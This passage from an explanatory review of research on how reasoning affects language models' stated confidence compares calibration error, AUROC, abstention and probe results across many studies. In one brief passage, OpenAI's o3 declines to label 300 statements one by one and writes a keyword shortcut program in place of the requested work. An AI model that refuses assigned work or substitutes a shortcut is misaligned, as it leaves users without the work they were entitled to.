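If an overconfident model states the same confidence on every test, its ECE falls by exactly as much as its accuracy rises, so accuracy and ECE have a correlation of −1. Mei and colleagues found a correlation of −1 for Gemini, close to −1 for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and −0.69 for Claude. Although each correlation comes from only five tests, most of the models seem to have stated about the same confidence on hard tests as on easy ones, so a low ECE on an easy test is weak evidence that the same model can be trusted on a hard one.

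The wording of the prompt made little difference. Mei and colleagues compared a plain request for an answer and a confidence with three more elaborate prompts, which asked the model to think step by step, to give a confidence at every step, or to give five ranked guesses. On average, none of the three clearly beat the plain request. Mei and colleagues attribute this to the fact that reasoning models write out their reasoning anyway, so a prompt that asks for it adds nothing. Asking for several guesses had greatly improved GPT-3.5's calibration two years earlier, but on questions without answer options.

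### Low, medium and high effort

Mei and colleagues tested the effect of longer reasoning by running o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at three depths. For o3-mini, they used OpenAI's low, medium and high reasoning effort settings. For Claude, they estimated how many thinking tokens each setting corresponds to and used those numbers as budgets. They left out the other two models because they couldn't control the length of those models' reasoning well enough.

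The results, averaged over the two models, differ from test to test.

| Questions | Accuracy, from low to high effort | ECE, from low to high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard, multiple-choice) | Up 10.8% | Down 5.5% |
| StrategyQA (easier, multiple-choice) | Little change | Little change |
| SimpleQA (facts, no options) | Up slightly | Up by much more than accuracy |

Confidence probably rose even on GPQA. If the figures are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, the ECE is average confidence minus accuracy. Accuracy rose by 10.8 points but the ECE fell by only 5.5, so average confidence must have risen by about 5 points, roughly half as much as accuracy.

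Longer reasoning was little help on SimpleQA, because a model that doesn't know a date usually can't work it out, but confidence still rose. This is the study's clearest case of longer reasoning making calibration worse, and SimpleQA was the only test without answer options. On the hardest multiple-choice test, calibration improved.

Averaged over all five sets, deeper reasoning went with higher accuracy and better calibration, so the claim in the paper's abstract that models become "even more overconfident with deeper reasoning" is stronger than the averages support. To support their conclusion, Mei and colleagues pooled the answers from all five sets and examined the distribution of confidence. With deeper reasoning, more answers had a stated confidence between 85% and 100%, while accuracy fell in some of the bands within that range, such as 90–95%. This would happen if weaker answers had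 moved up from lower bands without becoming more accurate.

Longer reasoning also produced more replies that broke the required format, especially on GPQA, where the traces are full of equations and scientific notation. The low-effort and high-effort results therefore don't cover exactly the same answers.

### Questions the models never got right

Calibration also worsened on the questions that a model got wrong at all three depths, where improving accuracy can play no part. With no right answers, the accuracy in every bin is zero, and the formula for the ECE reduces to the average stated confidence:

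$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|0 - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

As reasoning effort went from low to high, average stated confidence on questions the model kept getting wrong rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models may have given a different wrong answer each time. Mei and colleagues conclude that deeper reasoning reinforces a mistaken line of thought.

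That may be true, but confidence on such questions can also rise in a well-calibrated model. Suppose a model answers 100 questions after short reasoning and again after long reasoning, and is perfectly calibrated both times.

| | Questions | Stated confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Long reasoning, questions that became clear | 50 | 90% | 45 | 5 |
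| Long reasoning, questions that stayed difficult | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |

After long reasoning, the model gets 25 questions wrong, five with 90% confidence and twenty with 60%. If it also got those 25 questions wrong the first time, its average confidence on them rises from 50% to 66%. Yet its confidence exactly matches its accuracy at each level. The rise comes from using the answer key to select the questions on which good reasoning happened to fail.

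Questions that a model always gets wrong can therefore show how much more convincing its mistakes become, which matters to anyone who has to catch them, but not whether its calibration has worsened overall. The SimpleQA result is better evidence of overall calibration because it includes both right and wrong answers.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* proposes an explanation called hypothesis lock-in. In this account, the first few tokens of a reasoning trace commit the model to an answer, the rest of the trace builds on them, and confidence grows as the text becomes more consistent with itself, whether or not the answer is right. The experiment used only 47 trick questions, and 42% of the replies were usable. The theory predicts that expected calibration error (ECE) falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer, but the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.044 to 0.104 and then fell to 0.050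 and 0.015. These values are also inconsistent with the paper's report that average confidence without reasoning was 49 points above accuracy, because a gap that large means an ECE of at least 0.49.

### Having a fresh copy criticise the trace

If a long reasoning trace makes a model overconfident, reading the same trace critically might correct the overconfidence. Mei and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini on the three sets where calibration was poor. They had each model answer a question and state its confidence. Then they gave the reasoning trace to the same model in a new session and asked how likely the original answer was to be right. They didn't let the model change the answer in the new session, because models tend to waver between options when unsure, and that would have distracted from the assessment.

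The second prompt had three versions. The mildest included the earlier confidence and asked the copy to reason about how uncertain the answer was. A stricter one told the copy to look for flaws. The strictest did the same but left out the earlier confidence, so the copy had no number to start from.

The mild prompt slightly raised the average ECE, and more of the stated confidences were above 85%. Rereading an argument without being told to doubt it seems to have made the copy more confident in it. Both stricter prompts lowered the average ECE, especially on SimpleQA. But the strictest one made calibration slightly worse on StrategyQA, where most of the original answers were right.

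The averages combine models that changed in opposite directions. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet became less well calibrated, particularly on StrategyQA and SimpleQA. The share of answers it gave with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled. Mei and colleagues suggest only that something in how Anthropic built the model may be responsible. Claude started out the best calibrated of the group, so it had less overconfidence to correct, but that alone wouldn't raise its confidence.

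It is also unclear how the stricter prompts helped the other two models. The copies may have found real mistakes in the traces, as Mei and colleagues believe. Or the instruction to look for flaws may have lowered every confidence score, which improves an overconfident model's ECE even if the scores for right and wrong answers fall equally. AUROC would distinguish these explanations, because an equal reduction doesn't change how the answers rank, but the study reports only calibration errors.

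### Judging how confident experts are

Another experiment often cited against long reasoning tests whether models can identify how confident experts are in a statement, not how confident models are in their own wrong answers. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) label many of their statements with terms such as "medium confidence" to show how strong the evidence is and how far experts agree on it. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) removed the labels from 300 of these statements and asked models which one the experts had chosen: low, medium, high or very high.

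Suppose experts gave a claim about rainfall "medium confidence" and the model picks "very high". Lacombe and colleagues count this as overconfidence, but it is a wrong answer to a four-option question about how confident experts are. The model's confidence in its own pick could be 30% or 99%, and the researchers didn't ask for it. The experiment shows whether reasoning makes scientific claims look better established than they are, but it doesn't measure calibration in the sense used in the other studies.

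For the effect of reasoning, Lacombe and colleagues gave one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens.

| Thinking budget | Labels correct out of 300 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 41.7% |
| 64–192 tokens (best) | 135 | 45.0% |
| 768 tokens (worst) | 107 | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens | 125 | 41.7% |

The best and worst budgets differ by 28 statements, and the early gain is only ten, which could easily be chance. The average label changed more strikingly, from 6% too high with no thinking to 21.3% too high with 384 tokens. Lacombe and colleagues repeated the test on 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. There the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens, and accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model reasoned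 at all.

Lacombe and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning "consistently impairs" calibration, but their accuracy curve recovers at the largest budgets. The worst results come from budgets of a few hundred tokens, which is very little for a reasoning model. A budget that small may cut the reasoning off halfway, so the dip could reflect unfinished reasoning as much as excessive reasoning.

The task itself may reward shallow clues. When Lacombe and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 all 300 statements at once, it declined to label them one by one and eventually wrote a short program that assigned labels by keyword, such as "high" for "very likely" and "low" for "unlikely". The program got 40.7% right, almost as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off. Three college-educated people without expertise in climate science got 36.2%.

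Web search improved accuracy far more than reasoning did. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 48.7% of the statements correctly without search and 89.3% with it. For Flash, the figure rose from 45.0% to 88.3%. According to Lacombe and colleagues, models lack access to the right evidence more than they lack reasoning ability. But they don't rule out that the models may have found the labels themselves online. The IPCC reports are on the web, and each statement ends with its label in brackets, so a search for a statement can return its label.

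### Estimating a range

In a later experiment, search had the opposite effect. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for statistics such as the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely conscientious. They calculated the true values from survey and labour-market data, and chose statistics that don't appear word for word in published sources so that the models couldn't simply look them up. When four of the models could search the web, their estimates got worse more often than they improved. The median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. Only GPT-5.2 seemed to benefit, and that result may be chance. Two experiments can't settle how search affects confidence, but the contrast makes it more likely that the models in the climate study were finding the labels.

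The experiment was mainly a test of confidence. For each of 400 questions, a model gave an estimate and an interval that should contain the true value with 95% probability. The intervals actually contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the amount of reasoning, which is severe overconfidence. These rates can't be compared with an ECE on a multiple-choice test because none of the questions had answer options.

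Nine of the models could reason at low, medium or high effort. As a group, they were not significantly more accurate or better calibrated when they reasoned more. Their intervals got wider relative to their estimates, which is the right change for an overconfident model, but not by enough to clearly affect how often the intervals contained the true value.

Individual models did change.

| Model | Median error at low effort | At medium effort | At high effort | Questions without a usable answer (low / high effort) |
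|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.6% | 39.0% | 37.3% | 17% / 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.6% | 22.9% | 22.9% | 2% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 5.9% | 25.7% | 24.2% | 89% / 0% |

At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner usually used up its 2,000 thinking tokens before writing an answer, and the few questions it did answer were probably easy, so its results only appear to get four times worse with more reasoning. GPT-5.2 improved a lot between low and medium effort but hardly at all after that. Even at high effort, it was only slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason by default and had a median error of 38.7%.

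The choice of model mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's did so only 9.5% of the time. Hobor and colleagues suggest that reasoning can only recombine what the model has already learned and can't make up for missing knowledge. They corrected most of the overconfidence afterwards by using 30% of the questions to estimate how much to widen each model's intervals.

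### Stated confidence and the decision to abstain

A model's stated confidence is supposed to estimate the probability that its answer is right. Kumaran tested whether it behaves like such an estimate. In the main experiment, a model answers a question and then, in a separate prompt, rates its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a later prompt, it sees its answer and chooses whether to give it to the user or abstain. The model isn't told about this choice before it rates its confidence.

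Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs from the same confidence scores. The first is the usual one, the chance that a right answer has a higher score than a wrong one. The second is the chance that an answer the model later commits to has a higher score than one it later withholds. The table shows both for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, without reasoning.

| Confidence measure | AUROC for right or wrong | AUROC for commit or abstain |
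|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten-step scale | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Option probability, after temperature scaling | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Option probability predicts a model's later decision to answer or abstain about as well as it predicts whether the answer is correct. Stated confidence predicts the decision much better than it predicts correctness. Its AUROC was 0.16 higher for the decision on average across eight models, four sets of questions and several prompts. The abstention prompt originally warned that some questions had no correct option. The pattern held without that warning, even though GPT-4o then withheld 35% of its answers on one set instead of 72%.

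Some difference of this kind is expected. A person's forecast of rain predicts whether they will take an umbrella better than it predicts rain, because the forecast guides the decision but can be wrong about the weather. Similarly, if a model abstains whenever its confidence is below some threshold, its stated confidence will predict abstention well even if it is an honest but poor estimate of correctness.

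Kumaran tried to rule this out by removing the part of stated confidence that option probability could explain. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median AUROC 0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate signal of readiness to commit to an answer.

The result shows that a model's stated confidence and its later decision share a component unrelated to whether the answer is correct. It is less clear that this component is a readiness to commit. The same shared component would appear if the model misjudged how likely its answer was to be right and that misjudgement affected both replies. Either way, for a user, high stated confidence means that the model will probably stand by its answer, but is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

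Measurements inside two of Google's Gemma models suggest that the shared signal exists before either question is asked. Kumaran trained probes on the activations of Gemma 4 31B immediately after its answer. The probes predicted whether the model would later abstain (AUROC 0.94) much better than whether its answer was right (0.66). Kumaran also found a direction in the activations associated with stated confidence and removed the part it shares with option probability. Shifting the model's activations along the rest, towards low confidence, made the model abstain more often.

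### The same model with reasoning off and on

Kumaran ran one model, Qwen3 235B, both with and without thinking. Kumaran also added three wrong answers to each SimpleQA question, so that each had four options.

| Qwen3 235B | SimpleQA with options (off / on) | MMLU-Pro (off / on) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% / 81% | 43% / 87% |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.31 / 0.05 |
| AUROC for right or wrong | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.65 / 0.69 |
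| How much higher the AUROC for commit or abstain is | 0.10 / 0.16 | 0.05 / 0.18 |

With thinking on, the ECE fell sharply on both tests, mostly because accuracy rose. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence on MMLU-Pro went from about 75% to 92%, while its accuracy doubled. The same calculation gives a rise from about 92% to 95% on SimpleQA. Kumaran counts "Almost certain" as 95%, so nearly every reasoned answer must have had the top rating. That fits the AUROC of 0.54, which means the ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

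The SimpleQA figures also differ from those of Mei and colleagues, who found that more reasoning worsened calibration on that test. Their version had no answer options, whereas a list of four options gives a model something to reason about even when it can't recall the fact. The comparison isn't exact, because they used different models and compared short reasoning with long.

Stated confidence matched the model's later decision to give or withhold its answer more closely with thinking on, particularly on MMLU-Pro. Taken at face value, the results suggest that reasoning made stated confidence a better guide to what the model would do, but hardly a better guide to whether its answer was correct. But the two modes also differed in other ways. Kumaran sampled answers at random with thinking on, but used the model's most likely answer with it off. Kumaran also included the reasoning trace in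 both later prompts, so the same argument could influence both the stated confidence and the decision. And with thinking on, the model withheld fewer than 5% of its MMLU-Pro answers, so the AUROC for that condition depends on about two dozen withheld answers. When Kumaran compared reasoning models as a group with ordinary ones, there was no reliable difference in how closely stated confidence matched the decision.

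Reasoning changed which measure better identified mistakes on MMLU-Pro. With thinking off, option probability had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for stated confidence. With thinking on, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69 and option probability only 0.54, even though Kumaran measured option probability shortly before the end of the trace. On SimpleQA, option probability remained slightly better.

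### Numbers, words and "I don't know"

A model's stated confidence also depends on whether it gives it in words or as a number. Kumaran asked the ordinary models to rate the same answers on the ten-step verbal scale and from 0 to 100. The correlation between the two ratings was never higher than 0.51, and for one model on MMLU-Pro it was 0.03. Gemma 4 31B gave a score of 100 to 292 of 296 MMLU-Pro answers, of which 60% were right, but its verbal ratings varied enough to be of some use.

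Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, looked for the cause of overconfidence inside a small model, Qwen3-4B, with thinking turned off. They used very short stories in which logic alone determines how certain one can be. In one, a pencil is in the red, the white or the blue box, and it isn't in the white one. It might be in the blue box, but nobody could know. If the story also excludes the red box, the pencil must be in the blue one.

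For 300 stories of the uncertain kind, the prompt gave the model one of three ways to express its uncertainty, and which one it had to use made a very large difference.

| How the model could express uncertainty | Uncertain stories it treated as certain | Errors corrected by strengthening the uncertainty features |
|---|---|---|
| In words, such as "might" instead of "is" | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| By answering "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
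| By giving a score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

The last column comes from an intervention. Mazzaccara and colleagues used a *transcoder*, an extra network that breaks down a layer's computation into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. They searched for features that were more active in one kind of story and also pushed the next word towards "is" or "might". A small group of features drove the uncertain wording. They found no comparable group for certainty, which seemed to come from many features that were active in both kinds of story.

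They think certainty is this model's default, and that it uses uncertain wording only when the uncertainty features are strong enough to override that default. Their suppression experiments support this. When they suppressed the top 20 uncertainty features, the model stopped using uncertain wording altogether, even in stories where it had previously used such wording correctly. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features changed nothing.

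Strengthening the uncertainty features by a factor of 2.5 or more corrected nearly all the errors in wording, and tripling them corrected more than a third of the errors in the "I don't know" version. Strengthening them had almost no effect on the scores. In the stories where the model had wrongly given a 5, the average probability of that 5 was 0.95, and the features were too weak to change it. The model evidently contained the information that a story was uncertain, since it usually wrote "might", but that information hardly affected the score.

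The scores may look somewhat worse than they are. The model had to give its score without first writing an answer, so it isn't entirely clear what a 5 refers to, and a score of 4 already counted as uncertain. The analysis also covers only one model, which has 4 billion parameters and wasn't reasoning. A reasoning trace could change the scores, because the model could write out its uncertainty before choosing a number, for example by stating that the pencil could be in either of two boxes. Mazzaccara and colleagues leave that for future work.

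## Reasoning that makes stated confidence more accurate

A reasoning trace lets a model write out reasons its answer might be wrong before it states a confidence. This seems to have helped in one large comparison, in which Yoon and colleagues tested six reasoning models against ordinary chat models from the same families. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model's stated confidence was better on every measure they counted. But Mei and colleagues found reasoning models badly overconfident on hard questions. The two findings are compatible, because a model can be better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart and still be far too confident.

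### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

All the models have about 32 billion parameters. Three of the reasoning models (R1-Distill, OR1-Preview and QwQ) come from the Qwen2.5 family, and the others from GLM-4, EXAONE 3.5 and Qwen3. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain short factual questions without options. The other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

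Yoon and colleagues prompted every model to reason to an answer, then examine its confidence, and then choose a level on a ten-step scale. Three of the reasoning models usually skipped the second step, so they added a sentence to those models' traces to start it. This extra help doesn't seem to explain the results, because when the ordinary models got a separate turn to examine their confidence, their calibration on the factual questions stayed about the same or got worse.

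The table shows the non-mathematical multiple-choice questions. Each cell gives the ordinary model first.

| Ordinary / reasoning model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | SuperGPQA accuracy | SuperGPQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct / R1-Distill | 56.0% / 64.6% | 0.230 / 0.039 | 33.3% / 40.1% | 0.431 / 0.245 |
| GLM-4 / GLM-Z1 | 63.7% / 66.9% | 0.250 / 0.124 | 40.2% / 40.2% | 0.460 / 0.327 |
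| EXAONE-3.5 / EXAONE-Deep | 49.8% / 58.0% | 0.285 / 0.191 | 23.8% / 30.9% | 0.494 / 0.396 |

Both GLM models got 40.2% of the SuperGPQA questions right, so accuracy can't explain why the reasoning model's ECE was lower. If both were overconfident throughout, average stated confidence was about 86% for the ordinary model and 73% for the reasoning model. That is an improvement, but 73% is still far too high for 40% accuracy. The reasoning model's confidence also remained poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.572 compared with 0.516 for the ordinary model.

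On the multiple-choice sets, the count of 33 covers only the Brier score and AUROC. Including the ECE adds a fourth exception, R1-Distill on mathematical MMLU-Pro questions, where its ECE is 0.105 and its ordinary counterpart's is 0.094. Another problem with the count is that the preprint gives identical figures for QwQ and for Qwen3 with thinking on, across all six sets. Two different models are very unlikely to match on every figure, so one model's figures were probably copied from the other's. The version that Yoon and colleagues published at NeurIPS keeps the count of 33.

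The duplication matters because Qwen3 is the only model in the study that ran in both modes with the same parameters. The preprint does have separate figures for Qwen3 from a side experiment, in which models chose a phrase such as "Almost certain" without a number. Thinking lowered the ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA, and it raised the AUROC by about 0.11 on both. Accuracy rose by less than three points. The same-model result therefore holds on factual questions, but the preprint has no such separate figures for the multiple-choice sets.

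The reasoning models' advantage was less consistent when they had to state a bare probability such as 0.95. On NonambigQA, three of the four reasoning models tested this way had a higher ECE than their non-reasoning counterparts, meaning their stated confidence matched their accuracy less closely. Two of the differences were tiny, but GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.306 against 0.217 for GLM-4. The reasoning model still had the higher AUROC in all eight comparisons, so it was better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct.

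### How confidence changes along a trace

In one of the preprint's examples, R1-Distill is asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. Yoon and colleagues stopped the trace at many points and had the model give an answer and a confidence each time. The answer was always Cleisthenes, which is correct, but the confidence rose after the trace included the fact that he had created the council, fell when Pericles came up, and rose again once Pericles was ruled out.

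Yoon and colleagues tested whether such adjustments make confidence more accurate by cutting the traces into tenths and asking for an answer and a confidence after each tenth. They used the two factual sets because accuracy there hardly depends on where the trace stops. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily over the trace, and the trend was statistically significant on most measures. The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before any reasoning.

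This last result agrees with Fu and colleagues' finding that step-by-step prompting made option probabilities less reliable on MMLU. It suggests that the kind of reasoning matters, since both groups of models wrote out their reasoning but only one became better calibrated.

### Removing the alternatives

Yoon and colleagues then edited R1-Distill's traces to see which parts were responsible. In one test, they cut the passage where the model assessed its own confidence. In another, they used GPT-4.1 to remove or rephrase hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, they used GPT-4.1 to remove the alternatives and the backtracking, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. They gave R1-Distill each edited trace and had it state its answer and confidence again.

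| What R1-Distill read before answering | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

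Removing the alternatives hurt calibration most. It quadrupled the ECE on TriviaQA, to about the level with no trace at all, although accuracy barely changed. Telling the model to think about its own confidence made much less difference. Without the hedging phrases, R1-Distill stated either 95% or 65% confidence for almost every TriviaQA answer. The answers at 95% were mostly right and those at 65% mostly wrong, so the AUROC improved even though the stated confidence was too high overall.

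The edit that removed the alternatives is a harsh test, because GPT-4.1 kept only the material in favour of the final answer. A reader who sees only one side of a case will reasonably find it more convincing. In the experiment, objections in the trace lowered the stated confidence, and more so for wrong answers than for right ones. The experiment can't cleanly separate the effect of alternatives from that of hedging, because a passage that considers Pericles is also likely to contain a "maybe".

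The first and last rows also compare reasoned and direct answers from a single model. On TriviaQA, reasoning lowered the ECE from 0.150 to 0.042 and raised accuracy by only three percentage points. The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of reasoning, because R1-Distill was trained to reason before answering, so answering directly is unusual for it.

Ordinary models can pick up the habit from examples. When Yoon and colleagues put three of R1-Distill's traces in the prompt, all three ordinary models they tested became better calibrated on both factual sets. GLM-4 improved most, with its ECE on TriviaQA falling from 0.150 to 0.029, while Qwen2.5's fell only from 0.135 to 0.091. The published abstract describes the experiment as "fully isolating slow thinking" as the source of the gains. This slightly overstates the result, because the examples also demonstrate a cautious tone. But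 a cautious tone alone would lower every confidence by a similar amount, which would leave AUROC roughly unchanged, and GLM-4's AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

Yoon and colleagues made models keep reasoning by adding "Wait," to the end of finished traces, but this didn't reliably improve calibration. They attribute the benefit of reasoning more to its quality than its quantity.

They also found that the advantage of reasoning models grows with model size. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) warns that training small models for reasoning may weaken their ability to recognise what they don't know. Its reasoning models replied "I don't know" significantly less often on factual tests. Replying "I don't know" is different from stating a low confidence, and a model could get worse at one while getting better at the other.

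### Questions with many right answers

Looking for alternatives should matter even more when a question has several correct answers. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to find every solution to a problem, such as all the subsets of a list of numbers that add up to a target, or all the course timetables without a clash. The models then rated their confidence in the full answer from 0 to 100. Guan and colleagues compared this rating with recall, the share of correct solutions the model had found.

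They tested three pairs of models: Qwen3-8B with thinking off and on, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. On the timetables, the models with short traces tended to find a few solutions and report high confidence, and their ECEs were all above 0.78. Long traces reduced the ECE by at least 0.18. It fell below 0.10 for o4-mini but stayed above 0.56 for the two open-weight models.

Confidence also fell as traces got longer, and models with long traces became less confident on harder problems, while those with short traces did not. When Guan and colleagues stopped a long trace after different numbers of reflection steps, recall was higher and confidence lower after more steps. This is the opposite of the usual complaint that reasoning makes models overconfident. Confidence falls because each new solution to these problems is evidence that the earlier list was incomplete, whereas on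 an ordinary multiple-choice question, further reasoning often produces only more arguments for the same option.

The ECE values call for some caution. If a model's stated confidence means the chance that its list is complete, it should be close to 0% when the model has found half the solutions and can detect that the rest are missing, but scoring against recall would treat 50% as correct. This affects the comparison between short and long traces less, because Guan and colleagues scored both in the same way.

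### Easy and hard questions

Michael and colleagues asked all eleven models to reason on the multiple-choice questions, so their study can't show the effect of turning reasoning on, but it does show how a model's confidence varies with the difficulty of a test. The three multiple-choice sets were 995 science questions, 173 reading questions and 86 logic puzzles. The figures below are for the logic puzzles.

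| Model | Classed as | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 96.5% | 98.0% | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 95.3% | 99.7% | 0.05 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 96.5% | 81.5% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 45.3% | 71.4% | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 41.9% | 80.9% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 96.5% | 97.5% | 0.04 |
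| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 34.9% | 63.8% | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 36.0% | 85.6% | 0.50 |

The models that could solve the puzzles were mostly well calibrated, and the others were not. The labels "chat" and "reasoning" don't match this division. Flash counts as a chat model but can think before it answers. The two Claude models count as reasoning models but think at length only when a user turns that on, and their scores suggest it may have been off.

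DeepSeek-R1 and V3 share a base model. R1's average confidence was 36 points higher than V3's, but R1 was far better calibrated because its accuracy was 60 points higher.

Most models were underconfident on the easy sets. OpenAI's o3, for example, got 97.7% of the reading questions right but stated an average confidence of only 75.5%, for an ECE of 0.22. Michael and colleagues call the contrast between hard and easy sets the hard-easy effect, a pattern psychologists have long known in people. Confidence changes less than accuracy when questions get harder, so the same person or model is overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one. An improvement in accuracy will therefore usually lower the ECE on a hard test, even if the model has become no better at judging its answers, but it may raise the ECE on an easy one.

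In the age-at-death task, Michael and colleagues varied the difficulty but kept the same type of question, asking for the probability that the estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, and chat models had 0.150. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models.

Some of the reasoning models had an unfair advantage here, since they seemed to have memorized the official life tables that supplied the correct answers. Michael and colleagues found strong signs of this in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found almost none in Claude Sonnet 3.7's replies, but its ECE of 0.040 was still less than half that of the best chat model.

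### Asking before and after the solution

Asking a model for its confidence twice, once after it reads the question and once after it answers, makes it easier to see the effect of working through the problem. Both ratings are scored against the same answer, so any difference in ECE must come from the confidence. *Beyond Calibration* collected both ratings from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on trivia, mathematics problems from an online forum and logic riddles, none of which was a multiple-choice exam.

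| Model and questions | ECE (before / after) | AUROC (before / after) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 / 0.194 | 0.567 / 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 / 0.315 | 0.719 / 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 / 0.286 | 0.679 / 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 / 0.077 | 0.656 / 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 / 0.108 | 0.500 / 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 / 0.472 | 0.767 / 0.695 |

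Before Claude solved the mathematics problems, its confidence predicted which ones it would get right no better than chance, but afterwards its confidence was quite informative. The figures hardly changed on trivia, where there is little to work out. The exception is Claude on logic, where both measures got worse. *Beyond Calibration* suggests that long reasoning can create false certainty.

There is reason to doubt that exception, because the same researcher reports a different result for the same two models in another paper. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) gives Claude's ECE on logic after solving as 0.27, which would be an improvement. The other three values for Claude on logic match those in *Beyond Calibration* when rounded. GPT-5.4's ECE on logic before solving also differs, from 0.483 in *Beyond Calibration* to 0.38 in the other paper. The two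 papers name different sets of mathematics questions but report the same mathematics results to two decimal places. At least one paper must contain a mistake, which may affect the best-known case of reasoning making Claude's stated confidence less accurate.

*Beyond Calibration* also capped replies at 450 tokens, which is short for a logic riddle, so some answers may have stopped before reaching a conclusion. These are the newest commercial models with figures of this kind in either paper, but GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

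In a sample of 200 wrong answers, confidence usually fell after solving. For answers with invented facts, it fell from an average of 84% to 76%. Both averages are high for wrong answers, but the fall is the opposite of what Mei and colleagues found on questions that their models never got right.

Kale also ran the two-step procedure on five open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. In all 15 combinations of model and subject, confidence after solving had a higher AUROC than confidence before, and in 14 it had a lower ECE. Most of the gains were small. The average ECE on mathematics fell from 0.33 to 0.28.

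The models' activations held much more information about whether an answer was right than their stated confidence did. Kale trained simple probes on the activations to predict whether an answer was right. On logic questions, after the models had worked through them, the best probes had an ECE 0.18 lower than stated confidence and an AUROC 0.15 higher. The probes had learned from hundreds of graded answers, and the models had not. But the probes could only use information already in the activations, so part of the problem lies in turning that information into a stated confidence.

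### Rewarding accurate confidence

If the information is there, training can teach a model to use it. The usual reward in reinforcement learning for reasoning is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states, so the model earns no extra reward for expressing doubt.

A remedy is to subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Let $p$ be the stated confidence, let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the true probability that it is right. With a squared penalty, the expected loss is

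$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-c)^2\big] = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

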